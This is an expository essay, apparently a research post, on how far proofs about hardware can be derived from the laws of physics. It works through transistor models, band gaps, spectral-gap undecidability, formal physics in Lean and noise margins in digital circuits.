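Some revisions to the laws of physics would not undermine proofs about devices. Relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but for an airliner the difference is less than one part in 10¹². Quantum mechanics was a more serious revision. In 1890 a careful person could have taken Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism as axioms, on a great deal of evidence. But those axioms cannot explain why atoms are stable or why silicon conducts so differently from copper, so anyone who used them to reason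 about semiconductors would have gone badly wrong.

Experiments now cover much more than they did in 1890, when physicists had tested their laws on planets and steam engines but hardly at all on the insides of atoms. Accelerators have since tested the Core Theory at energies ten billion times those of a chemical bond. A future theory will have to reproduce those results, so it should leave the physics of chips almost unchanged. Omohundro accepts that some risk remains. He wants designers to be able to update their systems as physics advances, and to detect attempts to push a device outside the domain where its models are valid.

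The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has a more radical complaint. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) she argued that the fundamental laws, read as descriptions of what happens, are false. Take Newton's law that two bodies attract each other with a force

> *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

If the bodies also carry electric charge, the force between them differs from the one the law gives. Adding "if no other forces act" makes the law true, but then it applies to almost nothing. Physicists usually reply that the law gives one contribution to the total force, and that they know how to add up the contributions. Cartwright doubted that this works in general.

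The Core Theory weakens Cartwright's example, because a single equation covers both gravity and electricity. But nobody designs a device with that equation. Engineers use simpler laws that hold in carefully arranged circumstances. This is close to her argument in *The Dappled World* (1999) that laws hold where people or nature have arranged the parts of a system and shielded it from interference. She called such an arrangement a "nomological machine". As a contrast, she used Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blown about a city square, for which mechanics has no usable model.

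A packaged chip is a very good nomological machine. Its makers purify the silicon, steady the supply voltage and add metal shielding so that simple laws will describe it well. If Cartwright is right about such laws, any theorem about the chip has to include the shielding among its conditions of use, and physical attackers often begin by removing the shielding.

### Defining a quantum field theory

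A law can be true but too vague to serve as an axiom, because a proof assistant requires exact definitions of the objects involved. Chatterjee remarks in *Yang–Mills for mathematicians* that physicists make surprisingly accurate predictions with quantum field theories "without really understanding what these objects are".

A definition of a quantum field theory starts with a Hilbert space, a space whose vectors represent the possible states of a system. It also needs a rule, consistent with special relativity, for how the states change when an observer moves, turns or waits. The usual requirements, named after Arthur Wightman, also include the fields themselves and a state of lowest energy, the vacuum. Under these requirements, measurements cannot disturb each other if they are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other in time.

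These requirements are manageable for a free field, whose particles don't interact. According to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, researchers working with AI assistants have constructed a four-dimensional free field in Lean and proved that it satisfies a closely related set of axioms.

The formulas for theories with interactions tend to produce infinities. A common strategy is to replace continuous space and time with a grid of points inside a finite box, which keeps everything finite. The mathematician then shrinks the grid spacing towards zero and lets the box grow, adjusting the strength of the interactions along the way. The hard part is proving that the theory converges to a definite limit, that the limit meets the requirements, and that it still includes interactions.

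The best-known case is Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the modern account of the strong force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. The gap is puzzling because gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, have no rest mass. Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that most of the mass of ordinary matter comes from the motion and interaction of the particles inside protons and neutrons.

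In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence half of the Yang-Mills problem in Lean. A panel of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, agreed to examine the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in an early statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones. 陳 (2026) reports in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* that the panel accepted the proof on 9 November but admitted that it did not yet fully understand it. The mass gap half of the problem remains open.

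Lean had confirmed that OpenAI's proof was valid, but it took experts to notice that the formal theorem fell short of the announcement. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

An existence proof of this kind serves the same purpose as the consistency theorem for the inverter. Without one, mathematicians could spend years proving theorems about Yang–Mills theory even though no mathematical object has all the properties they assume.

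The result matters less for hardware than it might seem, though, because the theory in the proof contains no electrons or light. The Core Theory also works only up to an energy limit, so it does not need a grid spacing of zero. A spacing of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a proton, corresponds to 10¹¹ electronvolts. A cubic millimetre of silicon would contain about 10⁴⁴ such grid points, which is far too many to simulate but acceptable in a definition.

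Even so, the Standard Model is hard to put on a grid. The weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and the most natural way to place a left-handed particle on a grid also produces an unwanted right-handed partner. Overlap fermions, a technique from the 1990s, offered a way to remove the partners, but one ingredient remained unsettled for the full Standard Model for more than 25 years. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) reports that Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting OpenAI, proposed a complete definition in October, with GPT-6 Astra leading the detailed proof. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, Gross's group is also examining an AI result on the existence of the full theory of the strong force and on "completions of the Standard Model".

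A sensible proof about a chip would start from a less fundamental theory, in which electrons and nuclei attract and repel each other electrically. Mathematicians have had a rigorous version of that theory since Tosio Kato's work in 1951. It leaves out some physics, so anyone who uses it as an axiom has to say when the omissions are harmless.

### Physics in a proof assistant

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* includes a small example of how physics looks in Lean. It defines a particle as a package of three items: a real number called the mass, a real number called the velocity, and a proof that the mass is greater than zero. Nobody can construct a particle in Lean without supplying that proof. The kinetic energy is then defined as

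> *E* = ½*mv*²

The theorem is that *E* is never negative. The proof replaces "kinetic energy" with its formula, uses the fact that the mass is positive, and calls a standard routine for showing that such products cannot be negative. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and later proofs can use the theorem without repeating the steps.

The formula is accurate only at speeds well below that of light. At 60% of the speed of light it gives 0.18*mc*², while the correct value from relativity is 0.25*mc*². The example describes the particle as "nonrelativistic" only in a comment, which Lean ignores, so the velocity can be any real number, including one faster than light. The theorem would still hold with the relativistic formula, since that energy is not negative either, but a theorem that put an upper limit on the energy might not.

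The definition could easily be improved by requiring a fourth item, a proof that the speed is at most 1% of the speed of light. Lean would then reject any use of the formula at higher speeds. Within the allowed range, the formula is wrong by less than one part in 10,000, and this error bound could be proved as a theorem of relativity.

Larger libraries also start from whatever assumptions suit the calculation. Physlib, a shared library of physics in Lean, covers some basic electromagnetism and parts of quantum field theory, string theory and quantum information. It has no single set of axioms for all of physics, so each result is conditional on its own assumptions. One contributor might start from Maxwell's equations and another from a particular model of particles, and somebody may later prove that one starting point follows from the other.

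Even so, formalisation has caught mistakes that physicists had missed. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a condition for the stability of a theory with two Higgs fields, and the work in Lean showed that the condition fails in a marginal case. Another project checked the corrected proof of an important theorem in quantum information after people had found a gap in the original. Both were errors of reasoning, which proof assistants are good at finding.

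*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents Lean4PHYS, a framework for textbook physics with 200 problems from university courses and competitions, half of them in mechanics. Its library, PhysLib, is a different project from the similarly named Physlib. The library gives quantities units, so that a length and a time have different types. It states physical laws found by experiment as definitions and contains theorems proved from them.

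In one of the problems, an object's position after *t* seconds is 3*t*² − 2*t* metres, and the task is to prove that its acceleration is 6 metres per second squared and its initial velocity is −2 metres per second. The hypotheses include the standard formula for motion at constant acceleration, *x* = ½*at*² + *v*₀*t*, so the proof only has to match coefficients. Whoever applies the theorem must determine whether any real object moves this way.

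### Verified optical devices

Work in optics comes closer to what advocates of provably compliant hardware have in mind, because researchers have proved properties of designs for physical devices. Sofiène Tahar's group at Concordia University in Montreal used the proof assistant HOL Light to study optical resonators, in which light bounces back and forth between mirrors. Lasers depend on these resonators. A resonator is stable if a ray that starts near the central axis stays near it however many times it bounces.

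The method describes a ray by its distance *y* from the axis and its angle *θ* to the axis. Travelling a distance *d* changes *y* to *y* + *dθ* and leaves *θ* alone. A curved mirror of radius *R* leaves *y* alone and changes *θ* to *θ* − 2*y*/*R*. For two identical mirrors a distance *d* apart, one crossing and one reflection together multiply the pair (*y*, *θ*) by the matrix

> ( 1  *d* )
> ( −2/*R*  1 − 2*d*/*R* )

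Many bounces correspond to a high power of this matrix. The matrix has determinant 1, so its powers stay bounded whenever half the sum of its diagonal entries lies strictly between −1 and 1. Here that number is 1 − *d*/*R*, so the resonator is stable if *d* is less than 2*R*. The designer can guarantee this for any number of bounces without tracing rays.

The proof assumes the rules for rays. These treat light as thin lines rather than waves, and they replace the sine of each angle with the angle itself, which is wrong by about 0.2% at a tenth of a radian. The proof also assumes that the mirrors are perfectly shaped and as wide as necessary. Opticians know from long experience when these simplifications are safe. The group later formalised enough quantum optics to verify a simple optical gate for quantum computing, again assuming a model of the light and the components.

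This is useful engineering, and it resembles Gordon's work on circuits more than a derivation from the Core Theory. The axioms are simpler laws that specialists already trust in a familiar range of conditions.

### When a trusted law predicts infinite speeds

The Navier–Stokes equations show what can happen outside that range. They are Newton's second law applied to a fluid, and engineers use them for weather forecasts, aircraft wings and blood flow. For a fluid of constant density, with velocity **u**, they are

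> ∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side gives the effects of pressure (*p*, divided by the density), of friction within the fluid (*ν* measures its viscosity), and of any outside force **f**. The final condition keeps the density constant.

For about a century mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow obeying these equations always stays smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it does not. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning that the speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI's example needed a smooth but specially designed outside force, and critics felt that this exploited a loophole in the problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge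 and Tristan Buckmaster announced a proof that blow-up can also happen with no outside force, but 陳 reported that as of 29 November they had not published the computer calculations on which it depends. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that prizes also depend on the broad acceptance that comes from understanding a proof, so the institute's evaluation will take time.

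No real fluid reaches infinite speed. As the speed in the mathematical solution rises, the assumptions behind the equations fail. Water's density stops being nearly constant when its speed approaches that of sound, about 1,500 metres per second. The total kinetic energy also stays finite, so the infinite speed has to occur in a region that shrinks to nothing. Long before the speed became infinite, that region would be smaller than a molecule, too small for the water in it to be treated as a continuous fluid.

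Suppose a safety proof written in 2025 had included the axiom "From any smooth starting flow, and under any smooth outside force, a fluid moves smoothly forever according to the Navier–Stokes equations." The axiom would have looked harmless, and it agreed with all observed fluid behavior. OpenAI's proof shows that it contradicts ordinary mathematics, so adding it to Lean would have made every statement provable.

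The remedy is to put the domain of validity into the law. If *D* is the set of conditions in which the law is accurate to within some error *ε*, the axiom should have the form

> IF the system has stayed inside *D* up to time *t*, THEN the law holds at time *t* to within *ε*

The proof then has to show that the system never leaves *D*. It needs the law to predict where the system will go, so to avoid circularity it cannot simply assume that the system stays in *D*. A standard method is to show that while the system is in *D*, the law keeps it some distance from the edge. Physical quantities such as position change continuously, so the system would have to cross that margin to leave *D*, which the law rules out.

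Omohundro's weight on a spring is a simple case. A real spring obeys the law of motion only while it is stretched less than some distance *X*. With energy *E* and stiffness *k*, the weight never gets further than √(2*E*/*k*) from rest, so the spring stays inside its domain for ever if that distance is less than *X*. But this assumes that *ε* is zero. If there is no friction and an attacker can push the weight even slightly in time with its swing, each push adds energy and the weight eventually passes *X*. A proof that allows for such pushes has to assume either enough friction to absorb the added energy or a limit on how long the pushes can continue.

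## From fundamental laws to a transistor model

Tegmark and Omohundro write that physical systems can be "precisely modeled as formal systems". Engineers already have such a model of the transistor, a set of equations that gives its current at any combination of voltages. The second premise is that these equations follow from the laws of physics, with a known limit on the error.

The two ends of a transistor are its source and its drain, and the silicon between them is its channel. In an N-transistor, the source and drain contain added atoms, such as phosphorus, that supply free electrons. The channel has almost no free electrons of its own. The gate is a piece of metal separated from the channel by a thin layer of insulator. A high enough voltage on the gate pulls electrons into the channel, which lets current flow.

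Physicists and engineers get from quantum fields to that current in four steps:

1. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, reduces to the ordinary quantum mechanics of electrons and nuclei.
2. Quantum mechanics gives the energies that an electron can have in a silicon crystal.
3. Those energies, and the rate at which electrons collide with things, give equations for the flow of charge.
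4. The flow equations suggest a short formula for the current, which engineers fit to measurements.

### Electrons and nuclei

In quantum electrodynamics, charged particles push and pull on each other by exchanging light. Electrons in a solid move slowly enough that one can replace this exchange with an instantaneous electrical force, and treat each nucleus as a point. The energy then has only two parts:

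> *H* = Σ *p*²/2*m* + Σ *q*₁*q*₂/(4π*ε*₀*r*)

The first sum is the kinetic energy of all the electrons and nuclei, where *p* is a particle's momentum and *m* its mass. The second is the electrical energy of every pair of particles, with charges *q*₁ and *q*₂, a distance *r* apart. Kato's rigorous version of the theory has this form. Its numbers are masses, charges and constants of nature, which physicists have measured very precisely and which don't depend on the factory that makes the transistor.

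This step leaves out magnetic forces between electrons, the creation of new particles, and relativity. Relativity changes the energies by a fraction of about (*v*/*c*)², where *v* is the electron's speed and *c* the speed of light. The innermost electrons of a silicon atom move at about a tenth of the speed of light, so the effect on them is about 1%. The effect is smaller for the outer electrons, which carry the current, but it still creates a detectable gap of 0.044 electronvolts between some energies in silicon that would otherwise be equal.

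Physicists calculate such corrections as a series of ever smaller terms and compare the results with measurements of the light that atoms absorb. The agreement is excellent. This is by far the safest of the four steps, although the agreement is not a proved bound on the error.

### The band gap of silicon

Nobody can solve the resulting equation exactly for a piece of silicon. An exact description of several electrons needs a number for every possible arrangement of them. On a grid with only 10 points in each direction, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, and describing the 14 electrons of a silicon atom takes 10⁴².

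Physicists therefore simplify further. They hold the nuclei still, since a silicon nucleus is about 51,000 times as heavy as an electron. Mathematicians have proved bounds on the resulting error for molecules, under suitable conditions. Physicists also assume that the crystal repeats forever, with no edges or impurities, and they replace the repulsion among the electrons with an average field, in which each electron moves independently. The possible energies of such an electron form bands with gaps between them. In cold, pure silicon, electrons fill every band below a certain gap and leave the bands above it empty.

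The usual way to find the average field is density functional theory, the source of the band gaps that Byrnes mentioned. It rests on a theorem, proved by Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn in 1964, that the electron density determines the system's lowest energy. An exact formula for that energy therefore exists, but nobody knows a usable version of it. Physicists instead use approximate formulas, which have no proved limit on the error in the band gap. The simplest ones give a gap of about 0.5 electronvolts for silicon, about 0.6 below the measured room-temperature value of 1.12.

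That matters a great deal, because the number of free electrons depends exponentially on the gap. In pure silicon their density is

> *n*ᵢ = √(*N*c *N*v) × exp(−*E*g/2*kT*)

*E*g is the band gap, *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *N*c and *N*v measure how many states are available just above and just below the gap. At room temperature *kT* is about 0.026 electronvolts, so a gap that is 0.6 electronvolts too small multiplies the density by

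> exp(0.6/0.052) ≈ 100,000

Real silicon has about 10¹⁰ free electrons per cubic centimetre at room temperature, but the calculation would predict about 10¹⁵. Real silicon reaches that density at around 270 °C, well above the temperature at which an ordinary chip stops working. Part of the current that leaks through a switched-off device grows as the square of the free-electron density *n*ᵢ, so the prediction for that part would be too high by a factor of ten billion.

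One better method is GW. *Towards GW Calculations on Thousands of Atoms* (Wilhelm, Golze and colleagues, 2021) describes it as accurate for the energies of adding an electron to a solid and removing one, whose difference is the band gap. GW takes much more computing time, and the largest structures the paper studies with its faster version are ribbons of 1,734 carbon atoms. An error of 0.1 electronvolts in the gap would still change the density of free electrons about sevenfold. Physicists know that GW is accurate mainly because they have compared it with experiments. Chip engineers avoid the problem by using the measured gap.

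### Drift and diffusion

A free electron in a crystal behaves rather like a particle with an altered mass, and it keeps colliding with vibrations and impurities. Following each electron would be hopeless, so device physicists track only the density *n* of free electrons. The current through each unit of area is

> *J* = *qnμE* + *qD* d*n*/d*x*

Here *q* is the size of the electron's charge and *x* is the position along the channel. The first term is drift, the motion that an electric field *E* causes. The second is diffusion, the spread of electrons from crowded regions into less crowded ones. The mobility *μ* measures how easily electrons move through the material, and near equilibrium the diffusion coefficient *D* equals *μkT*/*q*. The drift-diffusion equation, conservation of charge, and the law that relates charge to electric field together determine the current in a transistor.

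The mobility comes from measurements. In very pure silicon it is about 1,400 square centimetres per volt-second, but impurities and a rough surface next to the insulator lower it. Both depend on the factory.

The drift-diffusion equation leaves out the wave behaviour of electrons, including tunnelling, in which an electron passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The equation also assumes that an electron collides many times while crossing the device. For simplified collision rules, mathematicians have proved that the equation emerges as the distance between collisions becomes tiny compared with the device. In a transistor channel that distance is roughly 10 nanometres, and the most advanced chips have channels less than 20 nanometres long, so the theorem is of little use for the transistors in a modern GPU. The theorem also assumes that successive collisions are independent,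 which physicists call molecular chaos. This is one of the assumptions that Omohundro would add as axioms.

One could skip this step and simulate the quantum motion of electrons through the device, atom by atom. *A Data-Centric Approach to Extreme-Scale Ab initio Dissipative Quantum Transport Simulations* (Ziogas, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that could handle more than 10,000 atoms. *Acceleration of Atomistic NEGF* (Luisier, Vetsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a silicon ribbon with 25,344 atoms, 5 nanometres wide, 1.5 high and 52 long. The ribbon's cross-section resembles that of experimental transistors with gates 6 nanometres long. The simulation included the forces between electrons and ran on 9,400 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer, each with eight GPUs.

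Even so, they could not simulate a working transistor. The voltage inside a transistor moves the electrons, and the electrons change the voltage, so the program has to repeat the whole calculation until the two agree. That would have taken too much computation, so they shortened the ribbon to 22 nanometres and imposed a voltage by hand. The forces between electrons widened the band gap slightly and had a moderate effect on the current. According to Luisier and colleagues, most simulations of this kind still ignore collisions.

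They also tried using machine learning to predict the table of energies that such a simulation starts from. For a type of memory cell, the predicted entries were off by only about 0.002 electronvolts on average, but they were still too inaccurate to fully reproduce how easily electrons get through the cell.

A simulation can also start from the right equations but leave out part of the device. *Efficient Simulation of Gate Leakage Currents in Ultra-scaled Transistors from First Principles* (2026) points out that the usual programs model electrons entering only at the source and the drain. Electrons can also tunnel through the insulator under the gate (1.8 nanometres thick in the paper's example). A program that omits this path cannot predict the resulting leakage, however accurately it solves its equations.

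### Compact models and fitted numbers

A circuit simulator may have to work out the currents of millions of transistors, over and over, so it needs a quick formula for each. Engineers call such a formula, or set of formulas, a compact model. When the gate voltage *V*G is below a value called the threshold voltage *V*T, the transistor should be off, but a little current still leaks through:

> *I* = *I*₀ × exp((*V*G − *V*T)/(*kT*/*q*))

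*I*₀ is the current at the threshold. This version is for an ideal transistor, in which the gate has perfect control over the channel. At room temperature *kT*/*q* is about 26 millivolts, so the current changes tenfold whenever the gate voltage changes by

> 26 mV × ln 10 ≈ 60 mV

An error of 60 millivolts in the threshold voltage therefore makes the predicted leakage wrong by a factor of ten. A chip with a billion transistors that each leak a billionth of an ampere wastes one ampere when idle, and it would waste ten if the thresholds were 60 millivolts lower. Predicting the leakage to within 10% would require knowing the threshold to within about 2.5 millivolts.

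The threshold voltage depends on the thickness of the insulator, the choice of gate metal, the number of added atoms in the channel and the charge trapped in the insulator. Nobody can deduce these from quantum mechanics, because they are facts about a manufacturing process. Chipmakers build test transistors of many sizes on real wafers and measure their currents at a range of voltages and temperatures. They then adjust the compact model's parameters until its curves match the measurements. The industry's standard models, such as the BSIM family from the University of California, Berkeley, have hundreds of these parameters. Some represent physical quantities, such as a thickness, and others only adjust the shape of a curve to fit the data.

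Physics still contributes a lot to a compact model. The exponential in the leakage formula comes from statistical mechanics, and fitting the parameters would not make the formula linear. But engineers determine the model's error by measurement, and only within the range of conditions they tested. Outside that range, a parameter included only to adjust the shape of a curve may be badly wrong.

Omohundro agrees that engineers get their models from a mixture of physics and experiment, and says that they need fewer experiments when they understand the physics better. He adds that experiments alone can support a probabilistic guarantee if the device meets the same mix of conditions in use as it did in testing. That helps an honest manufacturer estimate how many chips will fail, but an adversary can choose different conditions.

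### Habryka and Byrnes on whether the levels connect

Habryka and Byrnes disagreed about how well physicists understand chains of this kind. Byrnes accepted that nobody can put the equation of the Standard Model directly into a simulation of a transistor, and that each simplification loses some accuracy. But he thought the loss was "legible", meaning that specialists know which effects they have left out and why, and can check with a slightly more accurate calculation when in doubt.

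Habryka replied that the approximations are local. Physicists simplify differently for optical fibre, friction and semiconductors, and they have no general method for getting from a lower level to a higher one. Often they simply measure at the higher level, which tends to give smaller errors than building up from the bottom. He thought engineers cope by overbuilding, so that effects they cannot model do no harm. He expected this need to draw on measurements from several levels to be "the death of anything like formal verification".

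He conceded that physicists can rule out particular influences, such as gravity between molecules in freezing water. Byrnes was not claiming that anyone could calculate the freezing point from the Standard Model in practice.

*Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* distinguishes the claim that events at small scales fix everything at large scales from the claim that scientists can derive the large from the small. The first claim could be true even if a derivation needs extra assumptions that are too complicated for anyone to write down. Byrnes was mainly defending the first claim and Habryka was mainly doubting the second, so they disagreed less than it seemed.

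For the transistor, Byrnes is right about the first step, where physicists know what they have left out and roughly how much it matters. He is partly right about the band gap, because GW is the kind of better calculation he had in mind. However, getting a better answer from GW does not show how large the remaining error is, and a proof would need that information. Habryka's description is accurate for the compact model, where engineers measure the transistor because they get better numbers that way.

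### No general method for finding gaps

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no algorithm can take the description of an arbitrary material and determine whether it has a spectral gap. This might seem to rule out the whole project. A material has a spectral gap if the difference between its lowest and next-lowest energies stays above some fixed positive amount, however large the sample. The band gap is a different but related quantity, and a general method for calculating it from first principles would face similar trouble.

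The proof uses imaginary materials in which particles sit on a square grid and interact only with their neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. Cubitt and colleagues chose the rule so that the lowest-energy state contains a record of a computer running a program. The material has a spectral gap exactly when the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. An algorithm that could determine whether each of these materials has a gap would also determine whether each program stops, so no such algorithm exists. It follows too that for some particular materials, the axioms of mathematics do not settle whether there is a gap.

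As a sample of one of these materials grows, it may look more and more as if it had no gap, until a gap suddenly appears at some enormous size. No algorithm can compute that size in general. Physicists routinely calculate the properties of small samples and extrapolate, which would give the wrong answer for such a material.

But the result applies to infinitely large samples. A chip has a finite number of atoms, and for a finite system an algorithm exists, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Cubitt and colleagues also called their materials highly artificial and did not know whether the result would still hold if the materials were changed slightly.

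Later work partly answers that question. Mathematicians extended the theorem to one-dimensional chains of particles in 2020. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, then showed that the undecidability in those chains is unstable. The construction needs certain energies to cancel exactly. Adding an arbitrarily small energy to one particular state of each particle spoils the cancellation, and an algorithm can then determine whether there is a gap by checking chains up to a fixed length. They doubt that such a simple change would disrupt the two-dimensional version.

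*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap is undecidable even in the interior of an infinite material, where there are no edges to cause the problem. An algorithm can compute upper limits on the gap that are as close to the true value as one likes, but no general algorithm can compute lower limits that approach it. A chip designer would want a lower limit, because a larger band gap means fewer free electrons and less leakage.

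All of these theorems are about methods that must work for every material. A chipmaker needs results only for silicon and a few others, and physicists have proved that certain simple models do have a gap. Omohundro makes the same point in reply to critics of software verification, who often cite Turing's result as a reason it cannot work. He says verifiers don't have to handle every possible program, because they can write programs with the proof in mind. This is a good answer to the undecidability objection. The obstacle for silicon is that nobody has a rigorous and sufficiently accurate way to calculate its band gap.

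### Designing a transistor for proof

Designing for proof could help with transistors too. If the channel is a micrometre long, an electron collides about a hundred times while crossing it, so the equations for drift and diffusion are much better justified. A thicker insulator makes tunnelling negligible, and a higher supply voltage makes an error of 60 millivolts less important.

Such a transistor takes up about 2,500 times the area of one with a 20-nanometre channel, and it is far slower. That would be impractical for a GPU, but perhaps acceptable for the chip that guards a DNA synthesis machine. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had features of about that size and 1.2 million transistors, which is plenty for checking a digital signature. The approach makes the third step much safer, but the designer still has to measure the band gap, the mobility and the threshold voltage.

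Omohundro's other reply is that conserved quantities can bound a system's behaviour without anyone simulating it, as energy does in his example of a weight on a spring. The obvious candidate in a transistor is electric charge. Its conservation means that a steady current must be the same all along the channel, which Luisier and colleagues used to check their program. But conservation of charge doesn't determine how much current flows, so a calculation with the wrong band gap would pass the same test, as would one for a copper wire.

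Energy is less useful here than for the spring, because a transistor constantly takes energy from its power supply and turns it into heat. When no voltage is applied, the free energy in the equations for drift and diffusion can never rise. One can use this to prove that a disconnected transistor settles down, but the proof doesn't cover a transistor in a working circuit, which has voltage applied to it.

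Omohundro also recommends "verified scientific computing", which seems more promising. Such a program works with ranges instead of single numbers and rounds every result outwards, so the true solution of the equations is certain to lie inside the final range. If measurements put a threshold voltage between 0.37 and 0.43 volts, the program would return a range for the leakage current in which the highest value is ten times the lowest. A proof assistant could check that result. The theorem's hypotheses would include the measured range and the compact model itself.

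Omohundro expects proofs of this sort to take little effort. He argues that competent engineers already have an argument for why a design works, and that formalizing an argument makes it only about four to ten times longer. That may well be true of the reasoning from a compact model to the behaviour of a circuit. But much of transistor engineers' argument for the compact model itself is that its curves fit measurements of a few thousand transistors.

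## From voltages to zeros and ones

A compact model describes voltages that can take any value, while a digital model allows only 0 and 1. The third premise is that the digital model follows from the device model, which requires showing that voltages in a working circuit can stand for bits. *A Symbolic Execution Framework for Symbolic Timing Analysis of Digital Integrated Circuits* (Eigner, Ferdowsi and Schmid, 2026) describes the simplest scheme, in which a voltage counts as high if it is above a threshold, typically half the supply voltage, and as low otherwise. With only one threshold, a slight disturbance to a voltage near it can turn a 0 into a 1, so engineers leave a gap between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1.

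### Noise margins

Take an inverter with a supply of 1 volt. Four voltages describe how it treats bits (the values here are only illustrative):

- *V*IL = 0.4 volts is the highest input that certainly counts as 0.
- *V*IH = 0.6 volts is the lowest input that certainly counts as 1.
- *V*OL = 0.1 volts is the highest output the inverter gives for a 0.
- *V*OH = 0.9 volts is the lowest output it gives for a 1.

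The limits on outputs are stricter than the limits on inputs, and the differences are the noise margins:

> *V*IL − *V*OL = 0.3 volts for a 0, and *V*OH − *V*IH = 0.3 volts for a 1

If one inverter drives another, interference can shift the voltage on the wire between them by up to 0.3 volts without changing the bit.

Suppose the inverter's output falls gently from 1 to 0.9 volts as its input rises from 0 to 0.4. It then drops steeply from 0.9 to 0.1 as the input goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and falls gently again to 0 as the input reaches 1. On the gentle parts of this curve, the output changes by only a quarter as much as the input. If we feed 0.35 volts, a poor 0, into a chain of these inverters, the successive outputs are about 0.91, 0.02 and 0.99 volts. Each gate removes three quarters of the error, so errors don't build up along the chain.

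On the steep part, each gate multiplies differences in voltage by four. An input of 0.51 volts gives 0.46 after the first gate, 0.66 after the second, and 0.085 after the third. An input of exactly 0.5 volts gives 0.5 at every gate, however long the chain. Every inverter has a balance point like this, because a continuous curve that starts high and ends low must cross the line where output equals input. Engineers forbid inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 volts, but the laws of physics allow them.

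The third premise therefore holds as a conditional theorem:

> IF every outside input is below 0.4 or above 0.6 volts, AND interference on every wire stays within the noise margins, AND every gate has had time to settle, THEN every gate's output is below 0.1 or above 0.9 volts and is the correct bit

For a circuit without loops, the proof goes through the gates in order. If all the earlier gates give good outputs, the next gate receives good inputs, so its output is good too. The error bound is the same for a billion gates as for one. Tegmark and Omohundro ask for this kind of error bound in problem 9.7, and it works here.

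The condition about settling needs its own argument. Most chips store bits in flip-flops, circuits that copy their input when a clock signal rises and hold it until the next rise. The input must be steady for a short time before the rise (the setup time) and after it (the hold time). Engineers use static timing analysis to add up the worst delays along each path between flip-flops and compare the total with the clock period. According to Eigner and colleagues, this analysis is practical even for very large designs, while fully simulating the voltages in a circuit of a few hundred gates is infeasible for even a few tens of microseconds.

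These delays depend on the supply voltage. As Srinivas, Jones and colleagues (2025) explain in *Latch Based Design for Fast Voltage Droop Response*, a brief drop in this voltage slows every transistor. If the slowest path normally takes 900 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and the clock period is 1,000, a 12% slowdown is enough to make a flip-flop copy the wrong bit. The theorem's conditions must therefore include the supply voltage.

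### Proofs that start from circuit equations

The conditional theorem assumes that each kind of gate has the right voltage limits and delays. Researchers have proved such properties from equations for the gate's transistors. In the 1990s Keith Hanna, at the University of Kent, described transistors by inequalities that their voltages and currents must satisfy. Hanna could then prove that a gate gives an acceptable output voltage for every acceptable input. Inequalities suit this purpose because they can cover all the transistors a factory is likely to produce.

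A simple example shows how to get a delay from an equation. When a gate's output switches from 0 to 1, current flows through a resistance *R* and charges the capacitance *C* of the wire and the next gate. If *R* is constant and the supply is 1 volt, the output voltage after a time *t* is

> *V* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*RC*)

The output reaches 0.9 volts when *t* = *RC* × ln 10, or about 2.3*RC*. If *R* is at most 12,000 ohms and *C* is at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ farads, then *RC* is at most 14.4 picoseconds, so the output is always a good 1 after 34 picoseconds.

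A real transistor's resistance changes with the voltage, which makes the formulas harder to bound. Paulson and Behzad Akbarpour developed MetiTarski, a program that automatically proves inequalities involving exponentials, logarithms and similar functions. With Tahar's group at Concordia, they applied it to analogue circuits. The researchers solve a circuit's equations to get a formula for its voltage, and MetiTarski proves that the voltage stays within the required limits. In 2010 they extended the method to electrical noise and manufacturing variation, and verified an amplifier circuit and a voltage reference. The method works best when the equations have a solution that can be written as a formula.

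Mark Greenstreet and colleagues at the University of British Columbia studied circuits whose equations have no such solution. Their software calculates a region that contains every path the voltages could take. They define a proper digital signal by plotting its voltage against its rate of change and requiring the curve to stay inside a ring. A signal that goes round the ring swings all the way between low and high and cannot stop in the middle. They proved that if the input to a certain toggle circuit stays inside the ring, the output does too, and it changes half as often. Each toggle can therefore drive another, which gives a binary counter of any length. By 2007 their model of a toggle had seven variables.

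Proofs that handle only seven variables could still help verify a chip with billions of transistors, because designers build most digital circuits from a library of perhaps a few hundred kinds of gate and flip-flop. Verifiers could prove the properties of each kind once and use the conditional theorem to combine them. I think this is the most achievable part of a derivation from physics, provided that it starts from a compact model with measured ranges.

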